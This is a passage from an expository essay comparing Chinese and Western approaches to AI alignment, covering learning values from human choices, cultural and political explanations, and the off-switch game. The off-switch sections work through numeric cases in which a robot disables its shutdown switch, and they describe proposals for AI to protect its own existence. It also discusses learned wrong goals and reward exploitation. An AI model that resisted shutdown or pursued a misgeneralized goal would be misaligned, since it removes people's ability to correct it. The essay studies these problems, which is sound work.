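| Where could its values come from? | Observed choices, rules and selected motives, empathy, roles and virtues | Mainly observed choices and people's comparisons of behaviour |
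| What is the main long-term fear? | Usually a conscious machine with a will of its own | A capable machine with the wrong goal, conscious or not |
| What should people do? | Refrain from building it, prepare defences, or live with it as a partner | Solve the technical problems and agree on fair principles |

### Why a machine would let people halt it

The national ethical norms of September 2021 gave people the right to halt an AI system at any time. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute said the norms' control requirements would be extremely burdensome for companies. A company could still comply by installing switches and training staff to use them, but neither step would give a capable AI system an incentive not to interfere with the switches.

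Russell argued that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to keep running, even if nobody has given it a wish to live, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Wasil and Durgin report that in 2020 Fang Binxing, a computer security specialist at Guangzhou University, warned of AI that might evolve to the point of defending its "right to survive" and harm people to protect itself. Fang's concern is close to Russell's, but he expected self-preservation to appear at a certain stage of machine evolution. On Russell's argument, it could appear in any machine that plans well enough to predict that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task.

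In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the Berkeley group worked out when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot moves first. It can take an action without asking (which includes disabling the switch), switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose, for illustration, that an action is equally likely to be worth +4 or −6 to the human, who knows which it is. The robot knows only the odds:

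| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +4 | If the action is worth −6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +4 | −6 | −1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | +4 | 0 | 2 |

Waiting is best because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The robot needs no special instruction to obey, because its objective is the human's good and the human's decision is evidence of whether the action serves it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

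This result depends on several assumptions. The robot's only goal must be the human's benefit, and it must be uncertain what that requires. The human must know what the action is worth and decide accordingly. Waiting must cost nothing, and the human must be the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn from another source, it might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit the further assumption that both players know the odds. Engineers can't look up the right odds for a real robot, and a badly trained one could be confident about the wrong thing.

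Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. In the table's example, suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability p. Waiting is then worth

½ × (1 − p) × 4 − ½ × p × 6 = 2 − 5p

If the human is wrong more than 40% of the time, the expected value of waiting falls below zero and the robot does better by switching itself off. Overconfidence is more dangerous. If the robot is 95% sure the action is worth +4, the expected value is 3.5 for acting without asking and 3.8 − 4.1p for waiting, where p is the probability that the human decides wrongly. The robot will therefore bypass any human who is wrong more than about 7% of the time.

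Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no information about people's wishes has no basis for choosing which action to propose. The group found that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

The hardest assumption to keep is that the human knows what the action is worth, since people want advanced AI largely because it will know things they don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot with private information may avoid shutdown even when it is helping a perfectly rational human. Suppose only the robot can tell that the action is worth +4, and it cannot explain this. The human knows only the average of −1 and would block the action, so the robot gains the human 4 points by not asking. Communication helps the pair do better overall, but limited communication can make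 the robot defer less often.

The Chinese proposals mostly tried to restrain a machine regardless of its goals. Zhao Tingyang imagined a self-destruct device, Chen Xiaoping wanted to limit the setting in which the machine operates, and the Peking University team wanted rules for every action. These methods have an advantage, since nobody knows how to give a robot the pure concern for human benefit that the off-switch game assumes. But they leave the machine with a reason to escape, and it may become clever enough to do so. Engineers would do well to try to give machines good motives and also restrain them from outside, in case the motives turn out to be wrong.

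The off-switch game also has only one human, who in the most extreme reading represents all of humanity. If a hospital wants a system to keep running and a regulator wants it off, the game doesn't determine which of them the robot should obey. The Chinese norms are vague about this too, though they assign users and suppliers different roles.

### Learning values from people's choices

Zhu Song-Chun's learned utility functions are the Chinese proposal closest to Western work, because they resemble inverse reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in the basic technique. First, a robot that copied the preferences of a person who wants coffee would learn to seek coffee for itself. Designers can avoid this by giving the robot the fixed goal of serving the person. Second, and less obviously, a person who is just doing a task often teaches the robot poorly.

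In their example, a person makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. She can teach the robot more by making one of each. This loses her 0.04, but a robot that interprets the hint correctly will make 50 of each, worth 50.

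By contrast, the sitting study assumed that people's recorded choices were nearly optimal for them. But Zhu's later work on two-way alignment let people teach the robot, so by 2022 the two lines of research had become similar.

Christiano and colleagues dealt with behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate. Nobody could easily show a one-legged simulated robot how to do a backflip by moving its joints, but anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better of each pair. A neural network learned to give every clip a score, and the robot practised to raise its score. If two clips have total scores R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

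e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If two options have scores of 3 and 2, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions match people's choices as closely as possible. Zhu's inequalities also rank one state above another, but they work only if the preferences are consistent. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answered at random 10% of the time. Their robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

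The experiments also showed how this kind of value loading can fail. When the team collected all the comparisons for the video game Pong at the start of training instead of throughout, the scoring network learned only part of the goal. The player sometimes avoided losing points without trying to win any, so the same rally went on forever. The team avoided this by continuing to ask people for comparisons as the player's behaviour changed.

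A system can score perfectly in training and still learn a goal its designers didn't intend. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a maze in which every door is red and the system earns a reward for reaching a door. It could learn to look for doors or for red things, and either goal would earn the full reward. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, a system that learned to look for red things will still navigate the maze skilfully, but it will go to those objects instead of the doors.

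They therefore separated outer alignment, which means that the training objective matches what the designers want, from inner alignment, which means that any goal the system itself pursues matches the training objective. Their 2019 argument was theoretical, but experimenters later produced a similar failure in the game CoinRun. The AI player had learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin usually was, and often ignored the coin when the experimenters moved it.

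None of the Chinese cases from 2016 to 2021 separated these two problems. The closest is the armchair mistake in the sitting study, where Zhu's team found a wrong preference but did not ask how a more capable machine might act on one.

### Rules, empathy and virtue

The Peking University team took its methods for selecting an AI's motives directly from Bostrom. One of these was to give an AI modest goals. The team did not develop this idea, whereas Amodei and colleagues tried to turn a related one, an AI that has little impact on its surroundings, into something a computer could calculate. One measure they considered was empowerment, which is high when an agent's choices give it precise control over what happens next. Keeping empowerment low does not reliably limit an agent's impact, because a button that cuts power to a million houses has only two settings and so counts as only one bit of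 empowerment. Other researchers can check this flaw and try to correct it.

Zeng Yi's route from a sense of self to empathy has no close counterpart in the Western works. Zeng's robot needs a self, while Russell's has no interests of its own. Zeng's group later took the evolution of mammals as a model for moral machines, whereas Hubinger and colleagues used evolution as an example of training that produced the wrong goal. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet many decide not to have children. The group's hope is compatible with this warning, but the warning is more useful to engineers, because a process that rewards caring behaviour may produce real care or some other motive that happened to lead to the same behaviour during training.

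JeeLoo Liu's Confucian proposal was to have robots learn from a databank of virtuous people's actions. Gabriel considered a partly similar idea, having a machine learn good conduct from a moral expert, but objected that somebody would first have to decide who the expert is. Any method that relies on examples has the same difficulty, since people must choose the examples. Liu would choose virtuous people, but Confucians disagreed about what virtue requires of a robot.

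Gabriel also doubted that engineers could solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards. Reinforcement learning trains a system to get as much reward as possible, which suits moral theories on which people should produce as much good as possible. It is harder to see how such a system would respect rights, since a right forbids certain acts even when they would produce more good overall. Liu's roles raise a similar difficulty, because a nurse robot's duty of confidentiality should not give way just because breaking it would earn slightly more reward.

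Gabriel gave more attention than most of the Chinese authors to the question of whose values a machine should follow. He distinguished a machine that follows a person's instructions from one that serves their intentions, preferences or interests, or moral values. These aims can conflict even for one person. Someone recovering from alcohol dependence may ask for a drink, fully intend to have it, and be worse off for getting it. For a whole society, Gabriel thought the task was to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, without first deciding which morality is true.

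Zhu had put off the question, and the Beijing AI Principles referred to "human values" without discussing how those values differ among people. Zhao saw the conflict clearly but rejected value loading altogether. Gabriel's approach is more promising because any machine that acts needs some goals, but finding fair principles is as much a political problem as a philosophical one.

### Rebels and accidents

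Zhou Zhihua, Zhao and the Peking University team linked the long-term danger to consciousness, while the Western arguments do not require a system to be conscious. This makes the Western account easier to test, since researchers can test whether a system resists shutdown but have no agreed test for whether it is conscious.

Chinese and Western researchers were less divided over nearer-term dangers. Zhang Bo worried about unpredictable neural networks and Chen about open settings, and both concerns are close to Amodei and colleagues' example of a cleaning robot that moves to a factory. Chen proposed changing the setting, while Amodei and colleagues wanted the robot to detect that its surroundings were unfamiliar and act cautiously.

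The surveys gave no clear sign that Chinese respondents expected strong AI later than others did, and most of the Western arguments don't depend on when it arrives. A reward that encourages cheating is a problem in a weak system as well as a strong one, so researchers could start work at once. Zhou's warning left someone improving translation software with nothing to do except stay away from strong AI, whereas *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed five research problems that person could work on.

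The Chinese authors were more willing than the Western ones to discuss whether anyone should build the machine. Zhou and Zhao said no, Huang said that research could not stop, and Zhao also asked what kind of world order could enforce a ban. The Western work on assistance games and the experiments with video clips start from the assumption that somebody will build capable machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell mentions two novels in which societies ban all intelligent machines, and hopes for something less drastic. He admits that enforcement is a problem, because governments have done badly at containing malicious software. A method for building a safe machine doesn't protect anyone from a laboratory that won't use it, though technical researchers could reasonably leave the question of a ban to others.

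### Machines as partners

Several Chinese authors hoped for a relationship between people and AI that the Western works did not consider. Zeng wanted the two to live as partners with duties to each other, and the Confucian scholar Yao Zhongqiu welcomed machines as companions. Russell wrote that machines "are not entitled to pursue their own objectives", which rules out partnership in Zeng's sense.

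A partner with its own interests would change the off-switch game. In the table above, the robot loses nothing when the human switches it off. Suppose it counts each shutdown as a loss of c points. Waiting is then worth 2 − c/2, because the human switches it off half the time, and acting without asking is still worth −1. If c is more than 6, the robot does better to bypass the switch. Zeng's 2023 principles would have AGI protect its own existence as long as it does not endanger others. Its concern for others would have to be at least as reliable as its concern for itself, and nobody has shown how to ensure that.

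Even so, the duties cover something the game leaves out. If a machine could suffer or had a life it valued, switching it off would do some harm, even if no human minded. Bostrom had already written in English of his worry about suffering in digital minds, but these formal models did not include it. In an assistance game, a river likewise matters only as much as the human cares about it. Gabriel came closer to Zeng by asking whether AI should serve sentient creatures in general, though that view would still exclude rivers.

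Zeng also had a practical argument for treating other life well. Wasil and Durgin report that in 2023 he said a future superintelligence might see people as people now see ants, and that humanity was the biggest obstacle to living together. Western research on learned goals suggests a reason to doubt this argument. A machine's behaviour depends on what its training produced, so it would not automatically treat people well in return for good treatment. Human conduct may still matter if the machine learns from records of it, but engineers would then need to know what it had learned.

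### Alignment by name after 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, having trained it with a later version of the method that Christiano and colleagues had used to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Chinese companies that wanted their own chatbots to follow instructions needed similar techniques. Alignment, which had been a fairly distant subject for most Chinese engineers, became part of making a product.

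The clearest sign of the change is *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the whole field. It defines the aim of alignment as making AI behave "in line with human intentions and values". Most of the researchers worked at Peking University, with others at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Southern California and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They include Zhu and Gao Wen, one of the senior figures behind the 2021 paper on the risks of AGI.

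The survey divides the work into "forward alignment", which trains a system to behave well, and "backward alignment", which checks whether the training worked and governs how people use the system. The next round of training is meant to fix any problems the checks reveal. The survey's four objectives for alignment are robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. The Beijing AI Principles already included robustness and controllability as goals, but the survey connects them to particular methods and tests.

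The survey by Ji and colleagues also explains the danger without relying on "autonomous consciousness", which the paper Gao had co-authored two years earlier had invoked. It traces most failures to systems that exploit flaws in their reward or learn the wrong goal. It adds that awareness of its own situation, broad goals and access to resources could make a faulty system more dangerous. The survey also has a section on assistance games, so Chinese students could now read about Russell's approach and the work on learned goals in one paper.

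The definition still joins human intentions and values, which Gabriel had kept apart. A chatbot that helps a user write a convincing false rumour acts in line with the user's intentions but not with most people's values. The survey's four objectives partly reflect this distinction, since controllability concerns whether people can direct a system and ethicality concerns whether it respects human norms.

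Chinese researchers have since contributed results of their own. In 2025, a team led from Peking University won a best-paper award at ACL, the leading conference on language processing, for work on why alignment can be shallow. The team found that further training can easily push a language model back towards the behaviour it learned from the text it was first trained on. This is a problem for value loading because a little extra training by someone else may remove the good behaviour a developer has instilled. The problem is particularly relevant in China, where many leading developers let anyone download and retrain their models.

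Official language has changed too. In 2024, a national standards committee told providers of generative AI to be cautious about any model that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, according to Wasil and Durgin. Laboratories can look for these abilities in a model, but not for a will of its own. Scientists from China and the West, including Andrew Yao and Russell, have also signed joint statements on AI risk from a series of meetings. One statement, from 2023, recommended red lines that would require people to immediately shut down a system and every copy of it. The Chinese norms of 2021 had not mentioned copies, though a right to halt one copy of a program achieves little if another is running elsewhere.

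In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the speech. MIRI, an American institute that has worked on alignment since before Bostrom's book, collected such statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are not a balanced sample of Chinese opinion. But a speech by Xi carries more weight in China than the ethical norms of 2021, which had used almost the same words.

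The technical means of controlling AI are well behind the political language. In April 2026, Zeng told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that there was no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to avoid a catastrophic risk to people.

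## Do Confucian traditions explain the differences?

Confucianism may partly explain Chinese hopes of harmony with machines, since harmony is one of its central ideas, but the Communist Party also uses the word as a slogan. Some scholars also think China and the West differ less than they seem to. Other Chinese authors started from Marx, whose influence is missing from a contrast between Confucian China and the liberal West.

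### Guidance and limits

*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) gives the fullest cultural explanation. Fung and Etienne compared China's eight national principles of 2019 with seven requirements that an expert group drew up for the European Union. Both lists cover fairness, privacy and safety. They argued that approaches described in the same words can still differ, because cultures often disagree about which moral questions to ask.

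The argument begins with political traditions. Confucian thinkers favoured rule *for* the people by a virtuous and competent elite. European Enlightenment thinkers wanted to free individuals from the power of king and state, and the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century made Europeans more wary of collective goals. On this account, a Chinese committee describes an ideal for society to approach, while a European one sets limits that protect individuals. The wording of their principles fits this account. The European committee requires AI to be fair, while the Chinese committee wants developers to eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". In explaining fairness, the European committee mentions gender, ethnicity and disability, whereas the Chinese committee calls for upgrading all industries and reducing gaps between regions.

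Chinese privacy rules restrain companies but leave the state with full access to personal data. Fung and Etienne compare this to parents looking at their children's personal information in order to guide them, and they think citizens accept it because they trust the government. Popular culture adds to this trust. Mainland China was mostly closed to the outside world before the 1980s, so it missed much of the Western fiction in which machines rebel. China's surveillance network is called Skynet, the same name as the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Fung decided to work on robots after reading a children's story about robot servants and shopping by computer.

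Other scholars add, as Song Bing argued, that Chinese traditions don't place humans at the top of the universe. In *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, Di Toro (2026) finds traces of this view in official documents. The European experts wrote that human beings have a "unique and inalienable moral status of primacy". China's foreign ministry called for "people-centered" AI in a 2022 paper but did not claim such a status for humans in the paper.

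### Words from the party

The political explanation is that Chinese authors write about harmony because officials do. Hu Jintao, then China's leader, began promoting a "harmonious society" in 2004. Xi Jinping, who succeeded him in 2012, speaks of a "community with a shared future for mankind". The 2021 ethical norms call for building such a community, and the Beijing AI Principles and the 2019 national principles refer to it in their openings.

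*The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) describes aims that such language could serve. It reports that the government wanted AI to help it compete internationally, keep the economy growing and improve "social governance", which covers people's conduct as well as health care and pollution. Many people in China worried about moral decline after the upheavals of the Mao era and the market reforms, and the government saw improving citizens' morals as part of its job. For example, local social credit schemes publicly shamed people who didn't pay their debts.

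MERICS suggested that the phrase "human-machine harmony", read alongside the 2017 plan's call for guiding public opinion, might be meant to prepare society for more monitoring by AI. This is a guess about motives, based on phrases from two documents published two years apart. MERICS also warned against treating all academic research as driven by the state.

Roberts and colleagues' account is also only partly political. They expected Chinese principles to put more weight on social responsibility and less on individual rights, in part because of Confucian ethics.

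### Misunderstanding and one-way reading

Zeng Yi, whose Harmonious AI Principles are often cited as an example of the cultural explanation, also co-wrote a paper that makes a strong case for treating that explanation with caution. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) argues that mistrust between East and West comes more from misunderstandings, and less from real disagreements about values, than people often suppose. It found that claims about different values often lacked evidence. Both "Eastern" and "Western" thought include traditions that disagree with one another.

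In November 2019, China's Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps for failing to protect personal data, although foreign commentators often assumed that China cared little about privacy. Social credit was a patchwork of separate schemes, but many Western accounts described it as a single score for every citizen. Chinese observers, in turn, treated the United States as if it were the whole West.

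Such mistakes are hard to correct because few English-speaking researchers read Chinese, though Chinese researchers usually read English. In 2017, for example, Tencent published a book on AI strategy that analyzed ethics and governance in detail, but it received little attention in English.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accepted that deep disagreements would remain, such as over the relationship between the individual and the state. They thought people could still agree on practical rules for different reasons, as Buddhists and Western philosophers can both support human rights. This works until a new case arises in which those reasons lead to different conclusions. For example, a European official and Zeng could both support a user's right to switch off a chatbot. But if the chatbot were alive in Zeng's sense, his 2023 principles would protect it from being shut down at will, and he and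 the official would no longer agree.

### A Marxist answer

*Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* (Yuan, 2021) addressed the fears of Hawking and Zhao Tingyang about AI. Yuan Wei, who teaches at the School of Marxism of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, began with the Marxist idea of practice, the purposeful activity through which people change the world and themselves. Marx wrote that even the worst architect is better than the best bee in that the architect imagines the building before starting work. Yuan argued that AI has no such purpose, creates nothing new and doesn't know what it is doing. AlphaGo, for example, beat Lee Sedol without knowing that it was playing Go. Yuan concluded that AI is a product of human powers, a kind of "machine 2.0", and can't come to rule humanity.

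Yuan argued that the benefits and dangers of AI come from how people use it, which depends on the mode of production, and above all on who owns the machines. In Yuan's view, owners under capitalism use AI to replace workers, sell private data, enhance their own bodies and fight wars, while under socialism the same machines give everyone more free time. Yuan concluded that China had an unmatched institutional advantage in avoiding the major risks.

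The first half of this argument looks weak now, because AI has since produced new mathematics and a machine can pursue a goal harmfully without understanding it. The claim about ownership is more useful, because it raises the question of who profits from AI, which the literature on control often omits. But it doesn't support Yuan's confidence in China. Roberts and colleagues report that robots had replaced up to 40% of the workers at several companies in three export provinces, and that China's social safety net had gaps. The government had also chosen private companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to lead the development of AI. By Yuan's reasoning, private ownership should have brought some of capitalism's dangers to China.

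### What the principles contain

These explanations lead to different expectations:

| If the main cause is | One would expect |
|---|---|
| Confucian culture | Similar ideas in engineering papers and in other countries with a Confucian heritage, and little fear of AI |
| Party politics | More slogans in documents closer to the state |
| Misunderstanding and one-way reading | Similar content behind different words, and Chinese authors who cite English works far more often than the reverse |
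| Marxism | Attention to work and ownership, with people firmly above machines |

The two sets of principles support the political explanation fairly well. Harmony moved from twelfth place in the Beijing AI Principles to first in the national ones, while Zeng's idea of privacy for machines appeared in neither. Politics can't explain why Zeng proposed such privacy, since it isn't part of any party slogan. Politics better explains which of the scholars' ideas reached official documents.

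The timing slightly weakens the political explanation. Di Toro points out that Xi has used "harmony" less than Hu did, so a committee that only wanted to please the current leader in 2019 could have started with something else. But harmony had been on the party's official list of "core socialist values" since 2012, which made it a safe choice.

Documents from other countries are evidence against the cultural explanation. In 2019, Japan's government issued its *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, and Singapore also called for "human-centric" AI in a framework. Both societies have a Confucian heritage but different governments from China's. The Chinese norms of 2021 are also "people-centred". That phrase, *yi ren wei ben*, was another slogan of the Hu years, and it fits Yuan's Marxism better than it fits a world view in which humans have no special rank.

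Nesta described the use of harmony in ethics as unique to China, but Di Toro mentions a close parallel from Italy, where the Franciscan theologian Paolo Benanti hopes for cooperation between *Homo sapiens* and a "machina sapiens". Some passages that Fung and Etienne trace to Confucius could equally come from Marx. For example, a committee's aims of narrowing regional gaps and preventing monopolies over data sound at least as socialist as Confucian.

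The documents are also weaker evidence of a shared culture than their number suggests. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) traces the Chinese approach to a fairly stable, government-led group of officials, academics and companies. Zeng helped write both the Beijing and the national principles, which may be why harmony appears in both.

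### What the engineers read

The 2021 paper on AGI by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues cites Bostrom repeatedly but no Confucian source, although one would expect some trace of Confucian culture there if it had shaped technical work. This fits Fung and Etienne's view that engineers everywhere share a scientific training. In their sample from one year's NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, nearly 30% of the authors had a first degree from China, and more than half had a graduate degree from the United States.

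Di Toro found that Chinese essays on AI ethics refer to Western philosophy very often, while European and North American authors show very little interest in Confucianism or Buddhism. This imbalance helps explain why Zeng's ideas about partnership had little influence on alignment research. It doesn't explain why Huang's team linked the danger of AI to consciousness, since the team had read Bostrom, whose argument doesn't require AI to be conscious.

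Translation may explain some of the differences. The Peking University philosopher Han Shuifa criticised two Chinese translations of AI terms in his essay *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of AI") (Han, 2019). The usual word for "general" in AGI is *tongyong*, which also means "for general use", as of a tool. Han thought this sounded too passive for a mind equal to a human one and preferred *yiban*, "general" in the sense of not specialised. He also objected to *daili* ("proxy") for "agent", because a proxy acts on someone else's behalf, and proposed a term that means roughly "one that acts for itself".

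Readers who see AGI described as a multi-purpose tool have little reason to fear it, while those who see it called strong AI may imagine a conscious being. English has a similar ambiguity, because "agent" can mean an estate agent or someone who acts independently. Wording therefore can't explain the whole contrast, but it may lead readers to imagine different kinds of machine.

### Fear and trust

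Fung and Etienne wrote that the Chinese population had had "little appetite" for thinking about existential risk since the early 1990s. In the 2021 survey, 68% of respondents said strong AI posed such a risk. Most of them worked in science or scholarship, so their answers don't show what the wider public thought, but they make it hard to argue that Confucian culture had kept Chinese scientists from worrying about such a risk.

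The surveys that Fung and Etienne cite asked about AI in general. In one, Chinese participants accepted AI more and feared it less than Germans and Britons did. These results don't contradict the later survey, because people can welcome translation software and still fear a machine that surpasses them.

Survey data on public attitudes toward AI do not point to Confucian tradition as the explanation. In a 2020 Pew survey cited by Fung and Etienne, 72% of people in Singapore, 69% in South Korea and 65% in Japan thought AI was good for society, compared with 37% in France. But 67% of people in India, which has no significant Confucian tradition, thought so too. Fung and Etienne also acknowledge that the Japanese have fairly low trust in their government, and they attribute Japanese optimism to long experience with robots in factories and health care.

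Chinese people's trust also had limits. In 2018 Robin Li, a co-founder of Baidu, said that Chinese people would often trade privacy for convenience, and Chinese social media users attacked him for it. According to MERICS, more than 70% of respondents to a 2019 survey worried about facial recognition violating privacy. One man sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for requiring a face scan at the gate, and won. These complaints were mostly about companies, so they don't rule out the parental trust in the state that Fung and Etienne describe.

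### Philosophers who disagree

Philosophers who shared a culture still disagreed about AI. Zhao and Zeng both drew on Chinese tradition, but Zhao wanted to forbid conscious machines and Zeng wanted to live with them. Confucians used the doctrine of graded love both to welcome robots and to warn against them.

Han rejected the appeal to tradition altogether, writing that past ideas can't set limits on what people do today or in future. He wanted humanism to secure humanity's high standing in the age of AI, and he drew on Kant, Bostrom and Tegmark. In a thought experiment, he imagined early humans refusing cooked food, houses and clothes because these would change human nature, and argued that if they had succeeded, nobody would be here to discuss AI. He expected people to keep pace with machines through gene editing and brain implants, and thought pessimists wrongly assumed that only machines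 would improve.

The analogy leaves out speed. Engineers can copy a better program onto thousands of computers in a day, while an inherited genetic change takes a generation. More important for the cultural explanation, a philosopher at China's leading university defended human supremacy in the same year that the national committee put harmony first.

Defenders of the cultural explanation can reply that culture determines which questions scholars ask but not how they answer them, which is close to what Fung and Etienne say about ethics in general. This version is consistent with the disagreement, but it fits Zeng and the Confucians, who asked what people and machines owe each other, much better than it fits Zhou Zhihua and Chen Xiaoping. They asked whether to build strong AI and where current methods are reliable, and computer scientists outside China might have asked the same questions.

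### Causes that overlap

Cases are hardest to explain when culture, politics and practical need all favour the same outcome. Roberts and colleagues describe free medical check-ups for villagers by WeDoctor, a company backed by Tencent. The company linked the results to each patient's identification number and used them, without asking for consent, to train AI that suggests diagnoses to village doctors. A Confucian might defend this as putting the community first, and a critic of the party might see it as a sign that the state gives individuals few rights. China also had only 1.8 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 3.4, so a government with neither Confucian nor communist ideas might have been tempted to do the same.

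The party's use of tradition makes it even harder to separate culture from politics. Bell (2026), in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, calls China's mainstream political culture "Confucian Communism" because an officially Marxist system increasingly relies on Confucian tradition for legitimacy. Fung and Etienne's own account of the history suggests that the tradition was not continuous. Reformers rejected Confucian values in the May Fourth Movement of 1919, and the state later promoted harmony again. A scholar who wrote about harmony in 2019 might have learned the word from the classics, a party document or both.

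Early drafts of the national principles and records of the committee's discussions would help decide between the cultural and political explanations. Evidence that harmony came from Zeng and the officials simply accepted it would support the cultural explanation, while a late addition by a ministry official would point to the political one. Scholars outside the party's reach offer another comparison. JeeLoo Liu developed Confucian rules for robots in California, so the tradition can inspire work on AI without any pressure from Beijing, though harmony was not among her first rules.
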